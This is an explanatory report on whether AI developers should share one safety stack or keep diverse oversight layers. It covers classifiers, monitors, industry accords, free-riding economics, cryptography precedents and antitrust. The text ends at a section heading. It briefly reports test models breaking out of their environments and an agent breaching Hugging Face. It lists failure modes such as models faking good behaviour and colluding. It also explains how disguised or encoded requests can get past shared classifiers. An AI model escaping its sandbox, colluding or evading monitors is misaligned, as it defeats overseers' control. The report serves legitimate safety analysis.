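# Should AI developers share a common safety stack or keep their oversight layers diverse?

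## What a safety stack contains and what developers already share

A safety stack is the set of tools and procedures an AI developer places around a model to prevent, detect or stop harmful behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other large developers each run one. Much of the work is duplicated across companies, and some people in the field want developers to build the tools once and share them. Others want companies to keep using different tools, because a flaw in a shared tool would affect every company that uses it. A middle position is to set common standards that each company would meet with its own tools.

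The question has become more pressing as AI models do more work without a person watching. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached beyond their test environments. In four of Anthropic's cases, the models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

### One request through the stack

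Suppose a graduate student asks an AI agent (a model that can use software tools as well as write text) to plan an experiment on a flu virus and order the materials. The request is very probably innocent, but someone who wanted to start an outbreak might word it in much the same way, and the developer's safety stack has to handle both cases.

An input classifier first checks the student's message, often along with the earlier conversation. Safety classifiers are models that label requests or answers as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. The input classifier's label determines whether the message passes, is blocked or gets a closer check. This classifier has to be fast and use little compute because it runs on every message.

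The next protection is the model's own training, which teaches it to refuse some requests and to answer others only in part. OpenAI teaches its reasoning models the company's safety policies directly, and the models reason about those policies while working out a reply. OpenAI calls this deliberative alignment (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

An output classifier labels the drafted answer before the student sees it. It can catch problems that no check on the question could, such as a dangerously detailed answer to a harmless-looking question.

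The student wants an order placed as well as a plan written, so the model also has to act, and a monitor checks those actions. A monitor is a system, often itself an AI model, that follows what another AI does and flags anything suspicious. It reads the record of commands, web pages and purchases, and in some set-ups the model's written reasoning too. A flag may halt the agent or only put the case in a queue, depending on how the developer has configured the monitor.

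Human reviewers are the last layer. They read flagged cases and decide whether the alarm was false, whether to suspend the account and whether the policy needs changing. They can read only a small fraction of the traffic, so they depend on the automatic layers to flag the right cases.

Each of these components is an oversight layer. Developers also have procedures for getting useful work from a model they do not trust, mostly by limiting what it can access and having something more trusted check its riskier actions.

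Real stacks are more complicated than this. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers tuned to flag nearly everything in the subject area, which produces many false alarms. A larger model called Safety Reasoner then reviews what they flag. Sometimes this review runs in the background while the user is already reading the answer, and OpenAI steps in afterwards if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and loosens them as it learns the risks in practice. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total computing power.

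### Terms for failure and for diversity

Developers use several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, an approach called defence in depth. It works best when the layers fail on different occasions. If two layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss only about one in a hundred.

The misses are often related. Correlated failure means that components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, whatever the cause. For example, some requests may be hard for any classifier. Common-mode failure is a narrower term for several components failing on the same occasion because of one shared cause. If a developer builds both its input classifier and its monitor on the same underlying model, and that model cannot interpret a certain code, instructions written in that code may get past both.

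Layers can also depend on each other without sharing any parts. In OpenAI's biology safeguards, Safety Reasoner examines only the messages that the small classifiers pass to it. If they fail to recognise a message as biology, Safety Reasoner never checks it, however good it is. An outsider therefore learns rather little about how safe a stack is by counting its layers.

A monoculture is a population whose members share a design or component, and so share its weaknesses. The word comes from farming, but in this report the members are companies' safety stacks.

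"Diversity" has two meanings in this dispute, and people often confuse them. Diversity within a stack means differences between the layers that protect one developer's model. Diversity across developers means differences between developers' safety stacks. Either can exist without the other. If ten companies install an identical stack of four layers that work in quite different ways, an attacker has to defeat four different defences to do harm at any of them, but an attack that works at one company will work at all ten. If each company instead builds every layer on its own in-house model, a trick that beats one company may well fail at the next, but it might get through every layer at the first.

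Diversity within a developer's stack affects whether a dangerous request gets through, while diversity across developers affects how many companies it gets through at once. Evidence about one kind of diversity is weak evidence about the other. A shared tool can increase the first while reducing the second. If a small firm that has only a home-made filter adds a classifier that half the industry already uses, the firm gains a different kind of layer, but its stack becomes more like other developers' stacks.

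### What developers can share

Developers can share at least four kinds of things: finished tools, the models underneath those tools, standards and tests, and information about threats and incidents. The risk of common-mode failure differs greatly among them.

**Finished tools.** On 28 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, a framework for restraining AI agents. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations back it, including model providers and chip companies. Nvidia assumes that an agent's willingness to follow instructions is not enough protection, so it places the controls outside the agent's environment, where the agent should be unable to change or bypass them. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a combination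 of runtime controls and hardware monitoring. Companies that install such a platform unaltered run the same code, with the same bugs.

Nvidia had already launched a wider effort, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which TechCentral.ie covered on 28 July in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026). The launch followed an OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models for download. Members contribute open tools for security work. Microsoft's tool uses several AI agents to find exploitable bugs and debate them, and Hugging Face has offered a file format for model weights that cannot carry hidden code. Nvidia argues in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that open tools let defenders build from many suppliers and so avoid single points of failure. That is true only if defenders choose different tools, which openness alone does not ensure.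 The many inaugural partners include Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and SpaceXAI, but not Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic.

The clearest example of a shared model underneath safety tools is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes, of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Anyone may download, change and use its weights (the numbers set during training).

An older kind of safety classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It has to infer the policy from those labels, so the developer must retrain it when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the user gives the model a policy written in ordinary language along with the content to be judged. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The user can read the reasoning, decide what to do about the verdict and rewrite the policy without retraining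 the model. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum with a rule about posts that discuss cheating.

OpenAI tested both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once, counting an answer as right only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. Both beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model, on this test, but scored slightly below it on ToxicChat, a public set of real user queries to a chatbot. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and costly to run easily on all of a platform's content.

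Two companies that use gpt-oss-safeguard can have opposite rules, but both use the same model weights to interpret them. If the model fails to recognize a certain kind of disguised request, both companies may miss it, and rewriting the policy may not help. Different policies therefore vary what the companies forbid much more than how their classifiers fail.

OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that provides free safety software anyone can inspect, use and modify. ROOST helped identify what users needed, tested the model and worked on its documentation. It also runs the ROOST Model Community, where researchers and online platform moderators share results and advice on using open models. The main audience is online platforms, and Discord was among the early testers. Rival developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, are a secondary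 audience at most.

*A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, from the nonprofit ROOST, presents gpt-oss-safeguard as a core component of OpenAI's own stack. OpenAI more cautiously calls it an open implementation of the approach behind its internal model, Safety Reasoner, and reports separate test scores for the two. A weakness in the public model might therefore also exist in the internal one, but this would need testing. ROOST also stresses that no one can ever withdraw the release, which protects users if OpenAI changes its mind. However, if someone finds a serious flaw, OpenAI can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

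**Standards and tests.** Developers can build their tools separately and still measure them against the same benchmarks. ToxicChat is one such benchmark. Another is a moderation dataset that OpenAI published with a 2022 research paper and later used as a test. Any company can run its own classifier on either dataset and compare scores. Companies that use the same test share its definition of good performance and its omissions.

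**Information about threats and incidents.** Developers share this information partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A vulnerability might be a way of wording prompts that gets past a model's safeguards. Each company that receives a warning decides what to repair and how, so the exchange does not by itself change any company's stack. Warnings are most useful where companies have the same weakness, which makes them a partial remedy for monoculture.

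In October, a White House task force on AI told AI companies to report incidents to the government (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). These reports help other developers only if officials pass them on.

### The state of coordination in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary safety commitment at the White House. Press reports use two names for it. Mascellino and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (super intelligence is the administration's new official term for AI). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

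The six signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, which the September reports call xAI and the White House called SpaceX in December. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, and the AI business later took the name SpaceXAI, as *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* in The Free Press Journal recounts. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, is not a signatory.

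Under the accord, each company should set up "four layers of controls and auditing". These differ from oversight layers in the sense used above because only the first deals directly with models. It consists of internal controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intends) during training and use, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The other three check the people who run those controls. An internal team verifies that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it.

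The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the terms from the White House statement:

| What each company should have by then | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
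| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards inside the company for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by a committee of independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline in the table before an outsider had tested any of its controls.

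Citing people familiar with the matter, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, intended to create a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Authority's standards would cover how companies test models before release, how they report incidents, and what outside auditors need for certification. It is still unknown what the Authority could do to a member that ignored its standards. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order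 that would have provided it did not win enough support inside the administration.

On the terms reported so far, neither the accord nor the planned Authority would require companies to use the same tools. Companies choose whether to adopt common tools such as Nvidia's platform and gpt-oss-safeguard. The Authority would deal with common standards. The accord may not involve even those, because "minimum internal standards" could mean either one set agreed by all six companies or a separate set written by each. Only the promise of regular meetings clearly suggests a single set.

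Still, a common standard can lead developers to rely on the same tools without anyone deciding that they should. If the Authority's testing rules name particular test sets, every member will prepare its models for those sets. If only a handful of auditors are certified, the same few people, using the same methods, may examine most frontier developers.

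## The case for a common safety stack

Supporters of shared safety tools would welcome much of that convergence. They worry less about many companies sharing a weakness than about many having hardly any protection. They want someone to build the difficult parts once and let everyone use them, but they don't generally want the whole stack to be identical.

### Scarce expertise and data

A good safeguard needs people who understand the danger and people who understand how models behave, and few companies employ both. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) makes this case for ready-written safety policies. OpenAI says even experienced teams struggle to turn a broad goal such as protecting teenagers into rules precise enough for a classifier to apply, so some leave gaps and others block far too much. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an outside group that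 advised on the policies, says developers are often "starting from scratch". He hopes the policies will set a minimum level of safety across the industry.

The policies cover six subjects, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. Each is written as a prompt, so a small company can paste it into gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's classifier for applying written policies, and start filtering. The policies are surely better than what most small companies would write in the same time, though OpenAI gives no figures for how much they improve protection.

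Data is scarce too. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to hold training data, points out that some data probably makes models much safer, but that a developer who spends time collecting it may fall behind one who does not. The paper therefore proposes that the trust support the collection of such data and publish it, which would also let outsiders check it for faults.

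### Why companies spend too little on safety

A public good is something everyone can benefit from without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea to AI. A company pays the whole cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit, so it does too little and hopes to gain from the work of others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the incentive is weakest where harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell and colleagues, 2019) describes a possible "race to the bottom", in which each company cuts safety spending to move faster and all of them end up with less safety than they would like. Customers can ease this pressure by rewarding safe products, which gives companies a selfish reason to pay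 for safety.

The economist Hal Varian supplied a model of the problem. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, was writing about computer systems in general, not AI. Each participant chooses an amount of effort, x, at a cost of c per unit. The system works with probability P, which rises with effort, but by less and less. A participant gains v if the system works, so its expected payoff is P × v − c × x. Everything then depends on how the participants' efforts combine, and Varian takes three cases, each with a picture of a city's defences:

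- **Total effort.** Reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, as when many builders strengthen a single wall.
- **Weakest link.** Reliability depends on the smallest effort, as when attackers can climb the wall at its lowest point.
- **Best shot.** Reliability depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

Under total effort, each participant adds effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost, or v × P′ = c, where v is the value the participant places on reliability, P′ is the extra reliability from one more unit, and c is the cost of that unit. The best level of effort for the whole group is always higher because it counts everyone's gain, replacing v with the sum of all the v's. If participants differ, the one with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and the others do none.

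An example with invented numbers shows the size of the gap. Suppose the chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is units of effort, so each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Suppose also that six identical developers each value a working safeguard as much as ten units of effort. Acting separately, they will stop when the chance of failure is 1 in 10, because no single developer gains enough from further effort. The best level for all six together is 1 in 60. With twelve developers, the best level would be 1 in 120, but they would still stop at 1 in 10. The figures are the same under best shot, except that one developer makes all the effort.

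In the weakest-link case, by contrast, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant, so that participant sets the level of effort for all. If five of the six developers are as before but the sixth values the safeguard at only twice the cost of a unit of effort, the sixth stops at a 1 in 2 chance of failure and the other five have no reason to do better. Adding participants makes this worse when their costs vary, because a larger group is more likely to include one for whom effort is very expensive.

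AI safeguards are a mixture of best shot, total effort and weakest link. Designing a classifier is close to best shot, because other companies can copy a good one and the second-best design adds little. Collecting test cases and incident reports is closer to total effort. Protecting the public from the worst misuse looks most like weakest link, since someone who wants help making a pathogen can go to whichever capable model refuses least. Blomquist and colleagues similarly treat research breakthroughs as best shot, assessment standards as total effort, and basic safety measures in every country as weakest link.

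This mixture is the best argument for sharing. One capable developer can build the tool, and the careless ones can use it almost for free. In the example, a tool that cut the sixth developer's cost per unit to a fifth would lower that developer's chance of failure from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, the same as the others'.

However, the model supports common tools less fully than this suggests. For weakest-link problems, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and anyone who falls below it pays for the resulting losses. This sets a common standard, but developers can meet it with different tools. The model also does not account for correlated failure. It measures effort, so six copies of one classifier count the same as six different classifiers that took the same work.

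In Varian's model, an attacker gives up if the cost of attacking, relative to the prize, is higher than the cost of defending, relative to what the defender could lose. Sharing changes both sides of that comparison. Ten companies can split the cost of defending one classifier, but whoever breaks it can reach all ten with a single attack.

Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that companies may pay for less safety work if they must give it away. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and companies and governments will want to keep that research to themselves. This second concern applies less to monitoring tools, tests and incident procedures, which make up much of a safety stack and are easier to separate from capabilities.

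### Cryptography as a precedent

Supporters also argue that a widely used tool gets more testing and that a single fix can reach everyone who uses it. The main precedent for both claims is cryptography, the mathematics and code that keep messages and payments private.

Engineers learn early not to write their own encryption. Home-made encryption can pass every ordinary test of scrambling and unscrambling messages and still fail against an attacker who knows a trick that its author did not. So engineers normally use a published algorithm that outsiders have spent years trying to break, and a library of ready-made code that specialists maintain.

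*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied 312 published vulnerabilities in eight cryptographic libraries. In OpenSSL, the most widely used, programmers introduced at least one vulnerability for every thousand lines of code they added. Cryptographic software gained vulnerabilities up to three times as fast as the other software in the study. Only 27.2% of the flaws in the libraries were cryptographic, while 37.2% were memory-handling mistakes, which programmers can make in any kind of software.

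Blessing and colleagues conclude that the old advice against writing your own cryptography is right. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared specialist libraries with programs such as the Chrome browser, not with home-made cryptography. If specialists make this many mistakes, amateurs probably make more, but they didn't count amateurs' mistakes. They also found that more complex libraries were less secure, which is a concern for shared tools because they tend to gain features to suit all their users.

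Developers can still misuse good shared code. Blessing and colleagues cite work by Lazar and others on 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities, of which only 17% were in the libraries. Most came from programmers who used a library wrongly. An AI developer could likewise install an excellent classifier but give it a careless policy or run it on only half the traffic.

#### Heartbleed

The best-known case against shared code is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. OpenSSL had a feature called heartbeat, which let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for the same message back. The sender also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever lay next to them in the server's memory. Sometimes that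 included the private key a website uses to prove its identity.

Heartbleed, a bug caused by one missing check in OpenSSL, did widespread damage even by the lowest estimate. The internet company Netcraft found the affected feature, heartbeat, enabled on 17.5% of sites that used SSL encryption. Durumeric, Li and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24–55% of popular encrypted sites had been exposed. The often-quoted figure of 66% of websites, which Blessing and colleagues give as the upper limit, comes from a Netcraft survey. Netcraft pointed out that it was the combined market share of two web server programs that commonly use OpenSSL. Many of those servers did not offer encrypted connections or did not have heartbeat switched on.

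If each site had written its own code, the same mistake would have exposed only one site. But there would have been far more mistakes, and nobody would have been looking for most of them. With OpenSSL, someone had to find the flaw only once, and the maintainers could offer everyone the same fix, though each site still had to install it. After Heartbleed, OpenSSL's developers also simplified their code and adopted better practices, according to a study by Walden that Blessing and colleagues describe. Engineers kept using shared cryptography, and some made new versions of OpenSSL, such as LibreSSL and Google's BoringSSL, which gave sites more libraries to choose from.

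#### The discoveries of 2026

Heartbleed was a bug in one library, so sites that used another library were safe from it. A weakness in an algorithm is worse because it affects every library that implements the algorithm correctly.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that no system in production was affected. Public testing worked as it should, because it exposed the weakness before people depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world is just now choosing its next generation of algorithms and those that survive attack by AI will deserve real confidence. He allowed that AI might break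 all of them.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed". *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American security agencies confirmed that the discoveries affect some systems in use but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The two companies have not published their methods. They plan to move their own systems to newer algorithms by the middle of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

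Wide use and years of expert attack had therefore not been enough. An algorithm that passes testing has withstood only the methods people have tried so far, and AI brought new ones. New AI methods could likewise defeat a shared safety classifier that thousands of people have tested by hand.

NIST, the American standards institute, had already approved replacement "post-quantum" algorithms, which rest on different mathematics and are not affected by the weaknesses. But two of the central ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Other work that Anthropic published that week weakens the mathematics behind both, without breaking either in practice. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST (2026) has assessed the results and remains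 confident in its standards, but it wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

Otto thinks that being able to replace an algorithm now matters as much as its strength. This suggests that AI developers can share a classifier with much less danger if they can remove it quickly and have already tested a replacement built on something else.

The comparison with cryptography makes publishing AI safeguards look safer than it is. A good cipher stays secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key, so its designers lose little by publishing it. A classifier has no secret key, so anyone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can try disguised requests in private until one gets past it, and then send that request to the companies that use it. Outside testing is still valuable, but some testers will not report the flaws they find.

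### What competition law allows

Rival companies that agree to work together may break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the motive, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

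The lawyer Nicholas Felstead has examined what this means for AI safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives roughly this picture:

| What the companies do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, share incident reports or build safety-testing models together | Low |
| Exchange technical information | Low, unless it reveals prices, release dates or similar plans |
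| Agree to pause development if a model proves dangerous | High, because courts may see a limit on output |
| Agree on minimum prices to pay for safety work | Very high, whatever the purpose |
| Pause because the law requires it | None |

Sharing safety tools is therefore mostly safe under antitrust law, but a joint pause is not, even if the companies hire the same auditor. If every company promises to stop whenever the auditor fails any one company's model, the promises may still amount to a joint limit on output, though objective tests would give the companies a better argument in court.

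In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge, but that fear of one is enough to put companies off. Private parties as well as the government can sue, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public, and Felstead suggests that worry about regulators may have been the reason. It is hard to know how much this fear matters in practice, because companies that would rather not share have an incentive to cite it.

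Felstead prefers a legislative remedy. A 2015 law already exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier AI models. Congress could also amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The Act does not protect agreements to limit output, so Felstead would add a narrow, temporary exception for safety pauses.

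Congress may well do nothing. In that case, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research. The old guidelines had safe harbours too, but one required the partners to hold no more than 20% of the market, so it would be of little use to the largest AI developers. A company can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan in advance.

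A shared tool does not seem legally riskier than a shared standard. The 1993 Act gives the same basic protection to joint ventures, which can include producing and testing a product, and to organisations that develop standards. Its wording may slightly favour the tool, because it covers "any person" carrying out a joint venture contract, but for standards it mentions only the standards organisation and not its member companies.

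The companies' promises to each other matter more. Building a classifier together that each remains free to use restricts nobody's output, but a standard that bars members from releasing a model until it passes certain tests comes much closer to an agreed pause. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face this problem, since it would set rules for testing before release. The White House accord offers little help, because it creates no legal duty that companies could cite in their defence.

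### Whether editable policies prevent uniformity

Some supporters might reply that the fear of uniformity is outdated, because a company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard writes its own rules. OpenAI describes its teen policies as a "starting point", urges developers to adapt them, and recommends combining them with other safeguards.

But these companies share the model's blind spots, whatever their rules. Suppose three platforms have different rules about dieting, but all forbid encouraging anyone to starve, and teenagers begin to use a new code word for starving. If the model doesn't recognise the word, all three platforms will miss it, however strict their rules are.

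Once somebody notices, the platforms can add the word to their policies the same day. Editable policies are therefore a good way to fix a known blind spot, but they help much less with one that nobody has found, which is the kind an attacker will look for.

Shared policies can have gaps. OpenAI's six policies deal with content, and none covers teenagers becoming too dependent on a chatbot. The organisation everyone.ai, which had advised OpenAI, wrote a separate policy for that. Companies that copied only OpenAI's six would all have the same gap.

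OpenAI wrote the policies to work with other reasoning models as well as its own. A company could use the shared text, which would save it most of the expert work, and run it on another developer's model to avoid depending on the same weights as everyone else. How much this improves safety depends on whether that model misses different things from OpenAI's.

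## The case for diverse oversight layers

Supporters of diversity care most that oversight tools fail in different ways. A second tool that misses exactly what the first one misses adds cost but no protection, even if it scores very well on its own. Supporters would therefore sometimes choose a worse tool because it misses different things. They also worry that a shared tool gives too much power to whoever runs it, and that companies that all use one method will never find out whether another works better.

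### Training methods that fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for safety techniques that would fail under the same conditions. They took seven techniques, nearly all of them ways of training a model, and seven "failure modes", meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing:

- The technique costs so much money or performance that developers skip it.
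- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general (emergent misalignment).
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

For each of the 49 combinations, Dung and Mai judged from the existing literature whether the condition would threaten the technique. Their scores add up as follows:

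| Technique | How it works | Failure modes, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
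| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easy ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue | 1, and 2 unclear |

Dangerous generalisation is the most common threat, affecting every technique except Scientist AI. Sudden capability growth, early deception, emergent misalignment and the difficulty of judging work each threaten four techniques.

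The overlap is worst among human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, which are easy to adopt because they fit the usual way of building a language model. They share five failure modes and differ only in that collusion does not threaten human feedback, which involves no second AI. A developer that uses all three therefore has protection closer to one layer than to three.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ from the other techniques, but Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for some time, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for such work, since a private company that paid for it might fall behind. They also favour combining debate with representation engineering. Debate is one of the few techniques that early deception does not threaten, and representation engineering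 withstands most of the conditions that threaten debate. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition that threatens both, though nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

Dung and Mai argue for funding less reliable techniques because, in combination, they can be safer than one more reliable technique. For example, one technique might fail 1 time in 100, while ten others each fail 1 time in 10. If harm requires all ten to fail, and they fail independently, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion. But if the ten always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10, ten times higher than with the single technique.

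The same reasoning applies to a developer choosing a second filter. For illustration, suppose its current filter misses 10% of dangerous requests. One candidate misses only 5%, but the current filter misses all of those too, so 5% would still get through. Another candidate misses 30%, but its misses are independent of the current filter's, so only 3% would get past both. The developer should choose the second candidate, even though it misses six times as many dangerous requests on its own.

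Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their scores are judgements, not measurements. At least one score is doubtful. Their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but elsewhere in the paper they write that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count of failure modes from two to four. They also leave monitoring out of the comparison, though they expect it to be a valuable addition because it works so differently from the other techniques. How much it adds depends on the monitor. A monitor that is itself a language model, trained with the same kinds of feedback as the model it monitors, may have many of the same failure modes.

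A very capable AI could defeat every layer at once, however different they were. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favour of using many techniques, accepts that this is the weak point of the argument, but replies that the AI would not know exactly which protections it faced. If so, developers have a reason to keep some layers private, because a stack made entirely of published tools would lose that advantage.

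### Two firms and one ranking

Sharing a system can spread its flaws, but it can also do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two hiring firms can both end up worse off by adopting the same tool, even if it is more accurate than what they used before.

An example simpler than their model shows how. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, in which one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own committee has a 40% chance of mistakenly ranking the outstanding candidate last, independently of the other committee. A vendor then offers both firms a ranking algorithm that makes this mistake only 20% of the time. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

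| Who uses what | Firm 1 gets the outstanding candidate | Firm 2 gets the outstanding candidate | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use committees | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 its committee | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If Firm 1 switches to the algorithm, its chance rises from 42% to 56%. Firm 2's chance falls to 36%, so it switches too and gets 40%. Both firms now have a 40% chance, less than they started with, but neither will switch back alone because its chance would fall to 36%.

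The loss comes from the firm that hires second. When both firms use the same algorithm, the second reads the same list as the first and repeats its mistake. Two committees that each miss the candidate 40% of the time, independently of each other, would both miss only 16% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on either. Under this condition, a committee filling two posts should hire its top choice and then rank the remaining candidates afresh, instead of hiring the runner-up. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because more good candidates are left.

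The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the committees. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own committee, because a fresh ranking is better than choosing from what remains of the same list. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, the other firm eventually has no preference between the two. At that point, it would still be better off if its rival went back to a committee, because of the second condition, so both firms would do better with two committees than with one shared algorithm. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, although both would still be better off without it.

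The effect is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less than they would be with human evaluators. The effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, which in the example above means overlooking the outstanding candidate less than 16% of the time. It also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. In one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by using its rival's list.

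The theorem does not apply directly to AI oversight. When Google's classifier catches a dangerous request, that doesn't reduce the number left for OpenAI's classifier to catch, so neither company's accuracy hurts the other. A separate second check is still useful, but only where the same request goes through both checks, as it does within one developer's stack.

The case for diversity is weaker across developers. Suppose two developers each use a classifier that misses 20% of attacks. If they share the same classifier, 20% of attacks get past both developers and the rest get past neither. If they use separate classifiers whose misses are unrelated, only 4% of attacks get past both, but 36% get past at least one. Someone who needs only one capable model to help make a pathogen would therefore prefer separate classifiers, while someone trying to disrupt every company at once would prefer a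 shared one.

### Whether shared parts produce shared mistakes

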